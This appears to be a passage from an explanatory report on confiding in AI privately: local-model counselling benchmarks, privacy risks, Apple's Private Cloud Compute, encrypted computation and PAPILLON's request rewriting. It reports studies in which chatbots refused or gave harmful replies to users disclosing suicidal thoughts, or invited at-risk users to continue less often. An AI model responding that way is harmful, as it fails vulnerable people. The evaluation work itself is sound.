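On the two exams, the largest Gemma scores about as well as a server-hosted model that was the best in the world in the summer of 2025, while the phone models are far behind. OpenAI and its competitors have released much stronger models since then. For someone talking about depression, the long-conversation scores may matter more than the scores on science questions. If a model loses track of details, its replies may not take into account that the user said an hour earlier that they had stopped their medication, though few conversations are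 nearly as long as the test.

Small models have improved quickly. On both exams, Gemma 4 E4B beats Gemma 3 27B, which was released in March 2025 and needs about three times as much memory at 4 bits. Some of the improvement may come from thinking, which Google DeepMind did not use when it tested the older model.

The best server-hosted models have improved too, so it makes sense to measure the gap in months. Epoch AI found that models which fit on one top-of-the-range gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Its data end in August 2025, and it warns that the real lag may be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 tests, supports that warning. It put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers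 can't train for.

Estimates are more encouraging for open-weight models of any size, but the strongest of these are too large for a laptop. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, slightly more than the three months it had estimated earlier. The largest version of Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters and would need 1,200 GB of memory at 4 bits, while the version that fits on a good laptop has 27 billion parameters.

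The gap in months between local models and the best assistants has not closed much, but the models a laptop can run have become much more capable. Someone who was satisfied with the best assistant of early 2025 could now run a model with similar exam scores at home.

### The gap in counselling

Exam scores are a poor guide to how a model talks to someone in distress. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. It tested 33 models on the same 200 simulated conversations, most of them involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. GPT-4o played the patient for up to 20 turns, and the danger often emerged gradually. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and on transcripts that clinicians had rated, it matched their agreed judgement on 94.2% of items.

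The combined-risk score, out of 100, measures whether the model made sound clinical judgements and asked what a clinician would want to know about the danger. These are the best scores obtained with a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant.

| Model | Runs on | Combined-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Company's server | 96.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Company's server | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 to 32 GB laptop | 90.8 |
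| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Company's server | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 GB laptop | 84.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 16 GB laptop | 82.5 |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro | Phone | 52.4 |

A good laptop model did better here than one of Google's leading server-hosted models, and the 8-billion-parameter models scored only slightly lower. The smallest model did very badly. Almost every model scored near 100 for clinical judgement, so most of the differences come from how well they explored the danger, where scores ranged from 22 to 93. A weak model may sound kind and suggest a help line but never ask whether the person has a plan, has the means to carry it out, or is alone.

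Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B date from April 2025, and the test did not include the small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, so a current model of the same size may do better. However, Vowels and colleagues tested the models through online interfaces, and a 4-bit copy on a laptop may do slightly worse. They found no average benefit from extra reasoning, so a user who turns off reasoning to get faster replies probably loses little.

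Other studies find a larger gap in warmth and usefulness than in safety. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026), people rated replies to mental health questions. Most open-weight models were fairly safe, but two got low marks for guidance in more than 60% of cases, and raters found their replies correct but emotionally flat. Llama 3.1 came close to the closed models. *MindEval* (2025) scored longer supportive conversations out of 6, and the averages ran from 2.16 for Qwen3-4B, a phone-sized model, to 3.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger models did not always score higher, since Gemma 3 12B beat Gemma 3 27B. All the models did somewhat worse with patients who had severe symptoms.

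### When the user is suicidal

A person with depression may become suicidal during months of conversation, and may not say so plainly. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested whether more than 40 models could recognise suicide risk in Chinese group chats. Smaller open-weight models did much worse, and many models missed more cases when the researchers hid the obvious keywords. Judging a group chat is a different task from replying to one person, but in either one, a model that relies on the word "suicide" would miss someone who writes that everyone would be better off without them.

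Models can also fail by not encouraging a user at risk to keep talking. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd and Vaz, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees assessed OLMo-2-32b, an open-weight model that fits on a good laptop. The more signs of suicide risk the user gave, the less likely the model was to invite them to continue, though clinicians recommend the opposite. Someone alone with a local model might feel dismissed when they most need support.

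*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it is a mistake to address refusals by using an "uncensored" model, one altered to stop refusing requests. The study examined how eight models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Suppressing refusals made the models engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer, and sometimes made them riskier. Giving a model a response protocol written by clinicians reduced both refusals and risk.

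A local user can add such instructions because they control the text the model reads before each conversation, but the instructions have to suit the model. Vowels and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to listen, reflect and respond to danger with suitable support. It raised the weakest model's score from 52.4 to 70.3 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 84.5 to 81.4. A user at home cannot check whether such a prompt makes their model better or worse.

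Server-hosted models are not reliably safe either. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), GPT-5 gave harmful replies in 12% of tests about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5.2 in 29%, and GPT-5.1 in 44%, compared with 0.4% for Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support. Yet in K-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored higher on suicide than any other model. The two studies used different tests, and their differing results suggest that no single benchmark can establish whether a model is safe for a suicidal user.

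### What stays exposed

With a local model, no provider receives the conversation, so none can train on it, show it to contractors or give it to a newspaper's lawyers. But the conversation is on a device in the user's home, and it can be exposed in other ways.

| Route | What can get out | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and other tools | Search terms, such as the name of an antidepressant, go to another company | Turning the tools off |
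| The chat app | The app may send its maker crash reports or usage data | Turning reporting off, or staying offline |
| The home network | Other devices may be able to open the chat program | Letting only the user's own computer connect |
| Backups | A backup service may copy saved chats to a company's servers | Leaving the chat folder out, or using end-to-end encrypted backups |
| Malware | An intruder can read the screen, the keyboard and the files | Installing security updates |
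| Other people at home | Anyone who can unlock the device can read saved chats | A separate password-protected account |
| Seizure of the device | Police or an opponent in court may obtain saved chats, as the FBI did with Heppner's documents | Disk encryption, or not saving chats |

Even when a model runs locally, each web search reveals something to a search engine about what the user is discussing, which is easy to overlook. A small model benefits more from searching than a large one because it stores fewer facts. Gemma 4's training data end in January 2025, so without search it has no information about a drug warning issued or a local service opened since then.

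A user can create the network risk by following instructions. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 27B* gives a Windows command that starts its chat program and lets it accept connections from other devices. This lets someone use the model on their laptop from their phone, but other people on the same Wi-Fi could also reach the program unless a password or firewall stops them.

A local model protects privacy best against companies and strangers, but does little against people in the same house. Someone whose depression has to do with their marriage may most want to hide their chats from their spouse. For them, saving chats on a shared family laptop could be worse than using a provider's account whose password the spouse doesn't know.

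### What the user gives up

A local model can still suggest a help line, but no human reviewer will notice that the user is in danger or alert a trusted contact. Adults lose less than this suggests, because OpenAI's alerts work only if they have chosen a contact beforehand. Vowels and colleagues also note that general-purpose chatbots usually can't verify where a user is, contact the right service or confirm that help arrived. A local user can replace part of this protection by arranging regular check-ins with a friend and keeping a help-line number outside the chat.

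Users who run a model on their own device are responsible for updating it. When a company discovers that its hosted model responds badly to suicidal users, it can quickly change the model for everyone, but someone running an old download keeps the fault until they replace it. The advantage is that nobody else can change the model's manner or withdraw it during a difficult time.

Conversations also stay on the device where they began. The model on a user's laptop can't access a conversation held on their phone, and the phone can run only a weaker model. The user can share the history by copying it between devices or syncing it through a cloud service, but this creates another copy to protect.

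### Good enough, or a risk in itself?

Several researchers argue that open-weight models can already support people privately. *LLUMI* (2026) trained such models using upvotes on replies in Reddit's mental health communities, and concluded that they can provide high-quality help with more privacy. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), open-weight models were competitive with proprietary ones at writing subject lines for counselling emails. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) proposes supporting psychiatric decisions with three small models, further trained on clinical data, that run entirely on a phone.

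This evidence is fairly limited. Writing a subject line is far easier than responding to someone in despair, and community upvotes show which replies people like, which may not be the ones that help. The models in the first and third studies also had special training that an ordinary downloaded model lacks. None of these studies tracked whether people with depression recovered while using a local model.

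The opposing claim, that a weaker model is itself a danger, is well supported for the smallest models. A model that scores 52 on K-Bench fails to ask questions that could reveal an emergency, and a person alone with a phone may have nobody else to ask them. The claim is much less convincing for the larger laptop models. If a score of 90.8 makes Qwen3-32B too dangerous to use, then Gemini 3.1 Pro is too dangerous as well. Vowels and colleagues think the leading models are suitable for careful use in low-risk emotional support, and a laptop model shouldn't be trusted with more than that.

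Comparing models on identical conversations also leaves out a possible advantage of the local model, that people may tell it more. Health details are important in personal support, so a strong model given only some of them may give poorer advice than a weaker one given them all. No study has tested this directly, and many users tell ChatGPT everything anyway. The advantage matters most for people who would otherwise stay silent, such as a doctor or a pilot who fears that a record of depression could end their career.

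For the person in the example, a current 9- or 12-billion-parameter model on the 16 GB laptop is a reasonable choice for talking through low mood, sleep or loneliness, provided they also have someone to turn to. The phone model is better kept for short conversations on easier subjects. If they begin to think about suicide, they should contact a crisis line or a person they trust. If they won't, one of the strongest server-hosted models is probably safer than the model on their phone, even though a company may read what they write.

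## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a server its operator is not meant to read

A person whose phone can run only a small model gets better answers from a server, but usually has to let a company store the conversation. Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to avoid this. Its servers work on readable text, but Apple designed them so that its staff cannot see the text and none of it remains after the reply. Apple introduced PCC in 2024, and since September 2026 it has also handled the harder requests to Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant released with iOS 27.

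### Which model answers

Siri AI runs on models that Apple developed with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. Apple lists five of these models. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, stressed that they are not the models in Google's own products, in Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026).

| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
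|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core (3 billion parameters) | The user's device | Everyday language tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion work at a time) | Newer devices, such as the iPhone 17 Pro | Expressive voices, dictation, images |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers, on Apple chips | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers, on Apple chips | Creating and editing pictures |
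| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Google Cloud, on NVIDIA chips | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

Software on the device, which Apple calls the system orchestrator, coordinates these models. It can search an index of the user's messages, emails, notes and photos, and look up which apps can carry out a task. According to Apple (2026), both the index and the app list work entirely on the device. The orchestrator then gathers the information a model needs. If the task needs more computing power than the device has, the request goes to PCC, and the user does not choose whether this happens.

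Suppose someone asks Siri how to tell their manager about their drinking. The device might find the manager's recent emails and send the relevant lines with the question. The server would then receive the manager's words as well as what the user typed. Klosowski (2026) makes a similar point in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group: the new Siri is better at finding things on a phone because it has deeper access to what is there.

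Apple's own graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7% of text prompts, and the predecessor on 8.7%. AFM 3 Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly another 10%, so the average benefit of using Google's machines is fairly small, though it is probably larger for the complex tasks Apple reserves for them. The graders worked on general prompts and compared Apple's models with each other, so their ratings don't show how well Siri would do as a counsellor or how it compares with ChatGPT or Claude.

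Many people can't use Siri AI. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and at launch it worked only in English and was unavailable in China and on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*.

### What the user is told

In July 2026 Apple added a notice that asks permission before certain features send data to Google Cloud. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data* reports that it appears in the shape-generation tools in Apple's office apps on iOS 26, and in similar tools in the drawing app Freeform on iOS 27. Cult of Mac reports that people see the notice when they use the feature and can allow it once or always. MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) adds that Google is not allowed to train its models on the data or keep it long-term.

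It is unclear whether these features use PCC. 9to5Mac links the notice to the Google Cloud version of PCC, but Cult of Mac compares it to the warning Apple gives before passing a request to ChatGPT, which is outside PCC. A rule against training on the data would be unnecessary if Google could not read it, and Apple built its picture model for its own chips. The notice may therefore cover an ordinary Google service governed by a contract.

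These reports describe the notice in drawing and image tools, not in conversations with Siri. Apple does not mention Google in its privacy notice for Apple Intelligence, dated 14 September 2026. Someone who confides in Siri may therefore never learn that a message went to a machine in Google's data centre. To check afterwards whether it left the phone, they can turn on the "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report" in the privacy settings and export a list of requests.

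### Five requirements

Apple set five requirements for PCC in 2024 and says they are unchanged on Google Cloud. Each one blocks a different way of accessing users' messages.

| Requirement | What it demands | Attack it is meant to block |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses a request only to answer it, and keeps nothing afterwards | Someone searches old logs or stored chats, by burglary or by court order |
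| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, without relying on outside components such as load balancers | A machine elsewhere in the data centre records readable requests |
| No privileged runtime access | No administrator can open a window into a running server, even during an outage | An employee, or a thief with an employee's password, reads messages as they arrive |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can single out one user without attacking the system as a whole | A spy steers one person's requests to a server the spy controls |
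| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that it is what the servers run | The company publishes safe software and secretly runs something else |

To meet the third requirement, Apple gave up tools that engineers normally depend on. PCC servers have no remote command line, no debugging mode and no general-purpose logging. Only performance measurements that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave the machine.

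### One request, step by step

Suppose the device has decided to send the question about drinking to one of Apple's own servers.

1. The device asks for servers that can run the right model. A load balancer suggests a small group of them, without knowing who is asking.
2. Each server provides an attestation, a signed statement of the software it is running. The statement contains measurements, which are short fingerprints computed from the software. Changing a single character of the program would change its fingerprint. A chip inside the server, the Secure Enclave, holds the signing key.
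3. The device checks the signature and the certificate that Apple issued for that server. It then compares the measurements with a public log of approved software. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
4. The device encrypts the request with a fresh key, and encrypts that key so that only the servers it has just checked can recover it.
5. The encrypted request passes through a relay that another company runs. The relay knows the device's internet address but cannot read the request, and Apple receives the request without the address.
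6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the reply.
7. The server deletes the request and the reply. It also encrypts its disk with a random key that it replaces at every restart, so anything left there by accident becomes unreadable.

Apple still has to stop strangers from using its servers for free, which normally requires identifying each user. It uses blind signatures instead. In outline, Apple has a public key made of two numbers, *N* and *e*, and a secret number *d* that reverses the effect of raising a number to the power *e*. The device picks a random token *m* and a random number *r* to disguise it. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by *N*.

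- The device sends Apple *m* × *r*^*e*, and Apple confirms that the device is entitled to use the service.
- Apple signs what it received by raising it to the power *d*, which gives *m*^*d* × *r*.
- The device divides by *r* and is left with *m*^*d*, a valid signature on *m*.

When a request later arrives with *m* and its signature, Apple can verify the signature but has never seen *m* before, so it cannot tell which device sent the request. Apple may still record the request's approximate size, which feature it involved and how long it took.

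Limiting each request to a few servers reduces the damage from a break-in but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an attacker controls one of 10,000 servers, and each request is readable by ten of them chosen at random. The attacker can read at most 0.1% of requests, but a person who sends 1,000 messages over several months has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) that at least one falls within that 0.1%. Because the server keeps no data between requests, the device presumably has to resend the earlier part of the conversation with each new message, so one captured request could contain a whole evening's conversation. The attacker could not have targeted this person, but details in the conversation might identify them.

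### What the Google Cloud version adds

In its own data centres, Apple controls the building and uses chips and software it designs. On Google Cloud, Google owns the machines, and Intel and NVIDIA make the processors, so Apple uses confidential computing to keep Google from reading the data.

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the parts from Google's side. Intel's version, TDX, runs the software in a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the computer. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the Google software that manages the hardware can read only scrambled data. NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics processors isolate their work in a similar way, and data travels between the chips over encrypted connections. Google's Titan chip checks the software that starts the machine.

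A root of trust is a chip used to verify the rest of a computer. It signs attestations with a key that is meant to be impossible to extract. If the key leaks, an attacker can sign false attestations that look genuine. Apple therefore requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, wherever a compromised component could leak user data. It also keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC, to which entries can be added but not removed. An attacker who stole the key from a second-hand Intel processor would still need a signature from a second vendor's chip, and the processor would not be in the ledger.

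Encrypted memory also doesn't protect data if the software inside the virtual machine is faulty. The Google Cloud version does the initial reading of incoming data in a separate process, restarts shared software often, and keeps the decryption keys in a separate virtual machine that accepts no outside input. Apple also requires that outsiders be able to inspect Google's underlying software, so the two companies wrote an open-source version of it.

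In June 2026 Apple said that the Google Cloud version would gain its full protections gradually over the summer, so early testers did not have all of them. The company promised to publish the software and research tools, and to update its PCC Security Guide and give details of the research programme later in the year. As of early December, Apple does not appear to have published the updated guide, though the public has been using Siri AI since mid-September. Much of what outsiders know about the Google Cloud version therefore still comes from announcements by the companies that built it.

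### Copies outside the sealed server

PCC does not keep a conversation, but the Siri app saves past conversations and syncs them between a user's devices through Apple's iCloud service. Someone working on their drinking can therefore continue earlier conversations, which they could not do with a temporary chat. However, a spouse who can unlock the phone, or police with a warrant for it, may be able to read the history.

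Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* says that when a request needs a web search, Apple stores the query and uses it to improve its products, unless the user turns off "Help Apple Improve Search". Apple does not link Siri data to the user's account, so a query such as "can I stop drinking suddenly" would reveal little about who asked, but one that named a small town and a clinic might reveal more.

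Users can also choose to give Apple their conversations. Miller (2026) reports in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that a screen shown during Siri AI setup invites them to "Share Audio and Text" or choose "Not Now". If they share, Apple can collect what they say and type to Siri and train its models on it. In June, Apple had stated that it did not train its foundation models on users' interactions. Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, collects reports that "review personnel" may examine the shared data, and that it is unclear whether they are Apple's employees or contractors. Asking first is much better than the usual practice of training unless the user objects. But a person who taps "Share" during setup, perhaps to get to the new phone faster, gives Apple the text that Private Cloud Compute was built to keep from it.

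### What still has to be trusted

An iPhone will send PCC requests only to software that Apple has signed, as Apple executive Sebastien Marineau-Mes emphasised in Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). The restriction prevents Google from quietly substituting its own program, but privacy still depends on what Apple signs. Apple also writes the iPhone software that performs the checks.

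Apple could decide, or a court could order it, to sign a version of the server software that recorded messages. Phones would not use that version until its measurements were in the public log, and Apple could not later remove the entry without detection. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software for inspection, so a bad version could run for weeks before outsiders could examine it. The log therefore doesn't make such recording impossible, but it makes discovery likely, which strongly deters a company that uses privacy to market its phones.

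Even so, such an order would require much more of Apple than the 2025 order required of OpenAI. OpenAI only had to stop deleting chats it already held, while Apple would have to rewrite its servers' software and reveal the change to anyone watching the log.

Attestation also proves only which software is running, and that software may have faults. The security firm Trail of Bits had to base its review of the design, *PCC* (2024), entirely on Apple's announcement. Researchers have since been able to run PCC software on a Mac, which led to a finding in July 2026. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how one of the firm's researchers used Apple's tools to find a flaw in the program that prepares a server as it starts up. The flaw let an attacker plant files with full control of the machine and redirect its operating records. Apple paid a $150,000 reward.

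The case supports both sides. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google could have looked for a comparable flaw in the servers behind ChatGPT or Gemini in this way, and Apple rewarded the person who found this one. Yet the flaw was in software that Apple had approved, so a phone's check of the server's measurements would not have detected it. An attacker would apparently have needed control over the instructions a server receives at startup. Most criminals could not get that control, but insiders and people who have broken into a data centre might, and PCC is supposed to keep them out.

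Independent auditors check how Apple sets up, verifies and protects the servers, and Apple publishes a report on this every quarter. The auditors give no opinion on the AI services. The latest report listed in July 2026 covered the year to 30 April, before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

### Attacks with a hand on the hardware

NVIDIA overstates the protection its confidential computing gives when it tells users that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at their conversations, as attacks published in autumn 2025 show. Several teams of researchers placed a small circuit board between a computer's processor and its memory, where it could observe or interfere with the encrypted data passing through. The device for the Battering RAM attack cost about $50 and worked on an older type of memory. The device for TEE.fail cost under $1,000 and worked on the current type, including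 on machines with Intel TDX.

Encryption failed to protect the memory because these processors produce the same encrypted result whenever they encrypt the same data at the same location. An observer who sees that result repeat can work out what it stands for. TEE.fail used this to recover the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can present an unprotected machine as a protected one, and TEE.fail showed that this could also undermine NVIDIA's protection. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not meant to withstand an attacker with physical access.

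That answer is not enough for PCC, because Apple explicitly includes such attackers among those it wants to stop. Apple takes high-resolution images of the server components during manufacturing, then seals each machine and activates a switch that detects tampering. Several teams check the machines again when they reach the data centre, with an observer from outside the company. The memory is also harder to tap because Apple's chips have it in the same package as the processor instead of on removable modules.

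On Google Cloud, the ledger and the second root of trust protect fairly well against stolen keys, since a forged attestation from an unlisted machine should fail. They help less against someone inside the data centre who tampers with a listed machine and reads its memory while it runs. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone against such attackers, and its main remaining defence is that they cannot choose whose requests the machine receives. These protections are ample for someone worried about an employer or a former spouse, but a politician or dissident pursued by an intelligence agency has more reason to keep a confession on their own device.

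### Similar services

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips in sealed environments that the phone checks before sending data, and a relay hides the user's IP address. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google intends to add memory on the server, so that an assistant can continue a conversation on another device. This would help someone who returns to the same problem every week, but it gives up the simplest protection against theft, which is to store nothing on the server. Whether the memory stayed private would depend on whether only the user's devices could unlock it.

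In 2025 Meta introduced a narrower system, Private Processing, to summarise WhatsApp messages and help users with wording. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta cannot summarise them on an ordinary server. When a user asks for help, the app sends the messages through a relay to confidential-computing hardware, which processes them without keeping them. The people who wrote the messages may not know that a group member has done this.

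Confer, an independent assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of Signal, comes closest to what a person seeking counsel would want. It is a general chatbot that runs open-weight models on confidential-computing hardware and encrypts saved chats with keys that stay with the user. It doesn't require a particular brand of phone. Users give up access to the strongest closed models, though Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind them. Users also depend on a small company to maintain the kind of system that Apple needs several teams to run.

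OpenAI has staff review alarming conversations. A provider that cannot read conversations cannot do this, so any response to a suicidal user has to come from the model itself or from software inside the sealed server.

### Computing on encrypted data

All these services decrypt the message somewhere, so they depend on hardware to keep it hidden. Homomorphic encryption removes that dependence because the server calculates with encrypted numbers and never holds the key. An early scheme, illustrated here with numbers small enough to follow but far too small to be secure, shows how this can work.

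The user's secret key is 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the device adds a small even number, called noise, and a multiple of 101.

- 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714.
- 0 becomes 0 + 4 + 5 × 101 = 509.

To decrypt a number, the device divides it by 101 and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1, and an even one means 0. The server can add and multiply the two encrypted numbers without the key. Adding them gives 1,223, which leaves a remainder of 11 and so decrypts to 1, the correct sum. Multiplying them gives 363,426, which leaves a remainder of 28 and so decrypts to 0, the correct product.

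The noise makes the method slow. The original remainders were 7 and 4, and multiplication raised the remainder to 28. If the server multiplies by 714 again, the remainder should be 28 × 7 = 196, but this exceeds 101 and wraps round to 95, which is odd, so the user reads 1 instead of 0. Real systems use enormous numbers to leave room for noise, and many periodically refresh the encrypted data through a slow procedure called bootstrapping. A language model performs long chains of multiplications, so the noise quickly uses up that room.

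Encrypted versions of Llama 3 8B took 366.4 seconds on one H100 in tests by Fan and colleagues, and 94.5 seconds, also on one H100, in tests by You and colleagues. An H100 can read the model's 16 GB of weights from memory in about 5 milliseconds, and it probably takes about 10 milliseconds to process a 128-token prompt without encryption. By this rough estimate, the encrypted versions were about 37,000 and 9,000 times slower.

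Multi-party computation divides the secret between servers instead. To share the number 5, a device could send 37 to one company's server and 68 to another's, with both servers keeping only the last two digits of any result. Each number is random and reveals nothing by itself, but the two add up to 105, whose last two digits give 5. If the model has to multiply the secret by 3, each server multiplies its own number and they get 11 and 4, which add up to 15. Neither company learns anything about the secret unless they share their numbers.

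Multiplying a secret number by a known weight is easier than multiplying two secret numbers, which a model must do whenever it relates one word of the prompt to another. To multiply two secret numbers, the servers must exchange messages, and operations such as division take many rounds of this. In 2023, *PUMA*, which uses three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a reply of 100 tokens would take more than eight hours. Later systems are faster, but the constant traffic between servers still limits their speed.

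Cryptography of this kind is already practical for smaller jobs. Apple uses private information retrieval to fetch an item from a database without learning which item the device requested, for example when it suggests a picture to match a phrase the user often types. In one common method, the device sends an encrypted 1 for the item it is requesting and an encrypted 0 for every other. If the database holds 8, 3 and 9 and the device requests the second, the server calculates 8 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 9 × 0 and returns an encrypted 3. The server has to process every entry, because skipping one would reveal that it was not requested. One multiplication per entry is manageable, whereas Llama 3 8B requires about eight billion multiplications per token.

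## PAPILLON and its successors: rewriting a request before it leaves the device

Private Cloud Compute and encryption both send the server the whole message and try to stop anyone from reading it. With delegation, a local model changes the message's contents before sending it, which requires no special hardware or cooperation from the company.

### How PAPILLON works

In *PAPILLON*, Siyan, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) defined the task and built the system that later researchers compare their own with. The system handles a request in three steps.

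1. The local model reads the request and writes a new prompt that asks for the same help without the private items.
2. The server-hosted model answers the new prompt and never receives the original.
3. The local model reads the original request alongside the server's answer and writes the final reply.

Neither model needs extra training. The researchers used a program to search for the best wording of the local model's two instructions, one for writing the prompt and one for writing the reply. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model, better instructions raised the share of queries with high-quality replies from 71.8% to 85.5% and cut leakage from 17.4% to 7.5%.

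The test set, PUPA, contains 901 real requests from WildChat. They come from three categories in which people tend to write names and companies out in full: job and visa applications, financial and corporate information, and quoted emails. None of the categories covers counselling. The researchers tuned the instructions on part of the set and reported results on 237 other requests, which contained an average of three private items each.

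Leakage is the share of private items that a judge model still finds in the rewritten prompt, averaged over all the requests.

To measure quality, the judge compares the final reply with the answer ChatGPT originally gave the WildChat user. It decides whether the first answer is at least as good as the second, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped, because models often favour whichever answer comes first. If both verdicts are the same, the result counts as a tie and PAPILLON passes.

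The leakage scores are more reliable than the quality scores. A majority of human raters agreed with the judge's leakage score in 86% of cases. A majority agreed with its quality score in 71% of the cases where it had failed a reply and 65% of those where it had passed one.

### How much the server adds

| Arrangement | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the full request | 88.2% | 100% |
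| PAPILLON (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini) | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 81.5% | Nothing sent |
| GPT-4o-mini with private items blanked out | 77.2% | 0% |

PAPILLON's answers were nearly as good as those produced by sending the server everything, but so were the local model's answers without any help. Consulting the server added four percentage points, or about nine of the 237 requests, which could be due to chance. Blanking out the private items and sending the rest gave worse answers than using the local model alone.

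The smaller Llama models produced worse replies and leaked more. With Llama 3.2 1B, which would run easily on a phone, PAPILLON reached 58.0% quality and leaked 39.3% of private items. A weak model needs the most help from a server but is also poor at removing private details from a request.

Some failures had causes other than missing names. One user wanted PAPILLON to reword an email proposing an Uber to collect some equipment. The local model sent the server a question about safe ways to ship electronics. Leakage was zero, but the final email recommended a specialist courier instead of an Uber.

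### A counselling message, rewritten

The following invented example takes a longer version of the message about drinking through the three steps.

| Stage | Text | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | "My wife Karen left in March and I've drunk a bottle of wine every night since. I'm on sertraline. I drive a school bus in Millbrook, and on Tuesday my manager, Dave, smelled it on me. What do I say to him?" | Nothing |
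| Rewritten request | "Someone has been drinking heavily every night since a separation, and their manager has noticed. How should they raise it with the manager?" | The names, the town, the bus, the amount, the antidepressant and the smell of alcohol at work |
| Server's answer | "Ask for a private meeting. Be honest without going into detail, explain what help you are getting, and ask about sick leave. A doctor can help you cut down." | Any warning about driving, or about drinking while taking sertraline |
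| Final reply | "Ask Dave for a private talk. You could tell him that things have been hard since Karen left, that you have been drinking, and that you are seeing a doctor about it." | The same warnings, unless the local model adds them |

The local model can easily put the names back, and they hardly affect the advice. The job matters far more, because someone who drinks a bottle of wine at night may still have alcohol in their blood the next morning, so the most urgent advice is not to drive the bus. The request sent to the stronger model left out the job. The local model has the full details when it writes the final reply and may add the warning, but the user is then relying on the weaker model for the hardest judgement.

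By PAPILLON's measure, leakage here is zero, because the rewritten request no longer contains the names Karen, Dave and Millbrook. The provider still learns that someone using this account has probably been drinking heavily since a separation, because changing "I" to "someone" does little to hide who the request is about.

### Estimating how many people fit the description

Removing names also leaves details that together identify someone. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Siyan, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) adds an estimate of this risk to PAPILLON. A model picks out details with a known frequency in the population, such as a job or a town. For each detail, it estimates the share of people who fit it among those who match the earlier details. Multiplying the population by all these shares gives *k*, the estimated number of people who match the whole description.

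Suppose Millbrook has 20,000 residents, one in 1,000 drives a school bus, and one in 20 of those drivers separated from a spouse this year. Then *k* is 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 1, so the message identifies its writer even though it contains no names.

The researchers converted *k* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = log₂(*k*) ÷ log₂(400,000,000)

The system uses 400 million, the paper's figure for the number of English speakers, when it has no better estimate. A *k* of 1 scores 0, a *k* of 1,000 scores 0.35, and a *k* of 100,000 scores 0.58. Without the logarithms, the last two scores would both be almost zero.

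They then searched for instructions that improved both this score and the quality of the replies, using 166 real requests in which people disclosed things about themselves. The search did not aim to reduce leakage of names, but they measured it on the 237 PUPA requests.

| Local model | Quality, before and after | Leakage, before and after | Anonymity score (out of 100), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
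| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2%, 67.4% | 29.1%, 11.0% | 94.7, 95.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7%, 82.8% | 24.9%, 35.8% | 96.0, 94.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.4%, 79.7% | 35.1%, 66.5% | 93.7, 89.4 |

Only the smallest of these three models improved on every measure. The anonymity scores barely changed, so they probably contributed little to the search. They also seem to overstate anonymity. Qwen's final score corresponds to a crowd of about 49 million people, even though its prompts still contained two-thirds of the private items. The likely reason is that the estimate omits names because they have no obvious population share.

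The method relies on a model's recall of census figures, and Siyan and colleagues have not checked those figures against real ones. It is a promising way to warn users that a job and a town together could identify someone, but it does not yet reliably count how many people match.

### Sending only what the task needs

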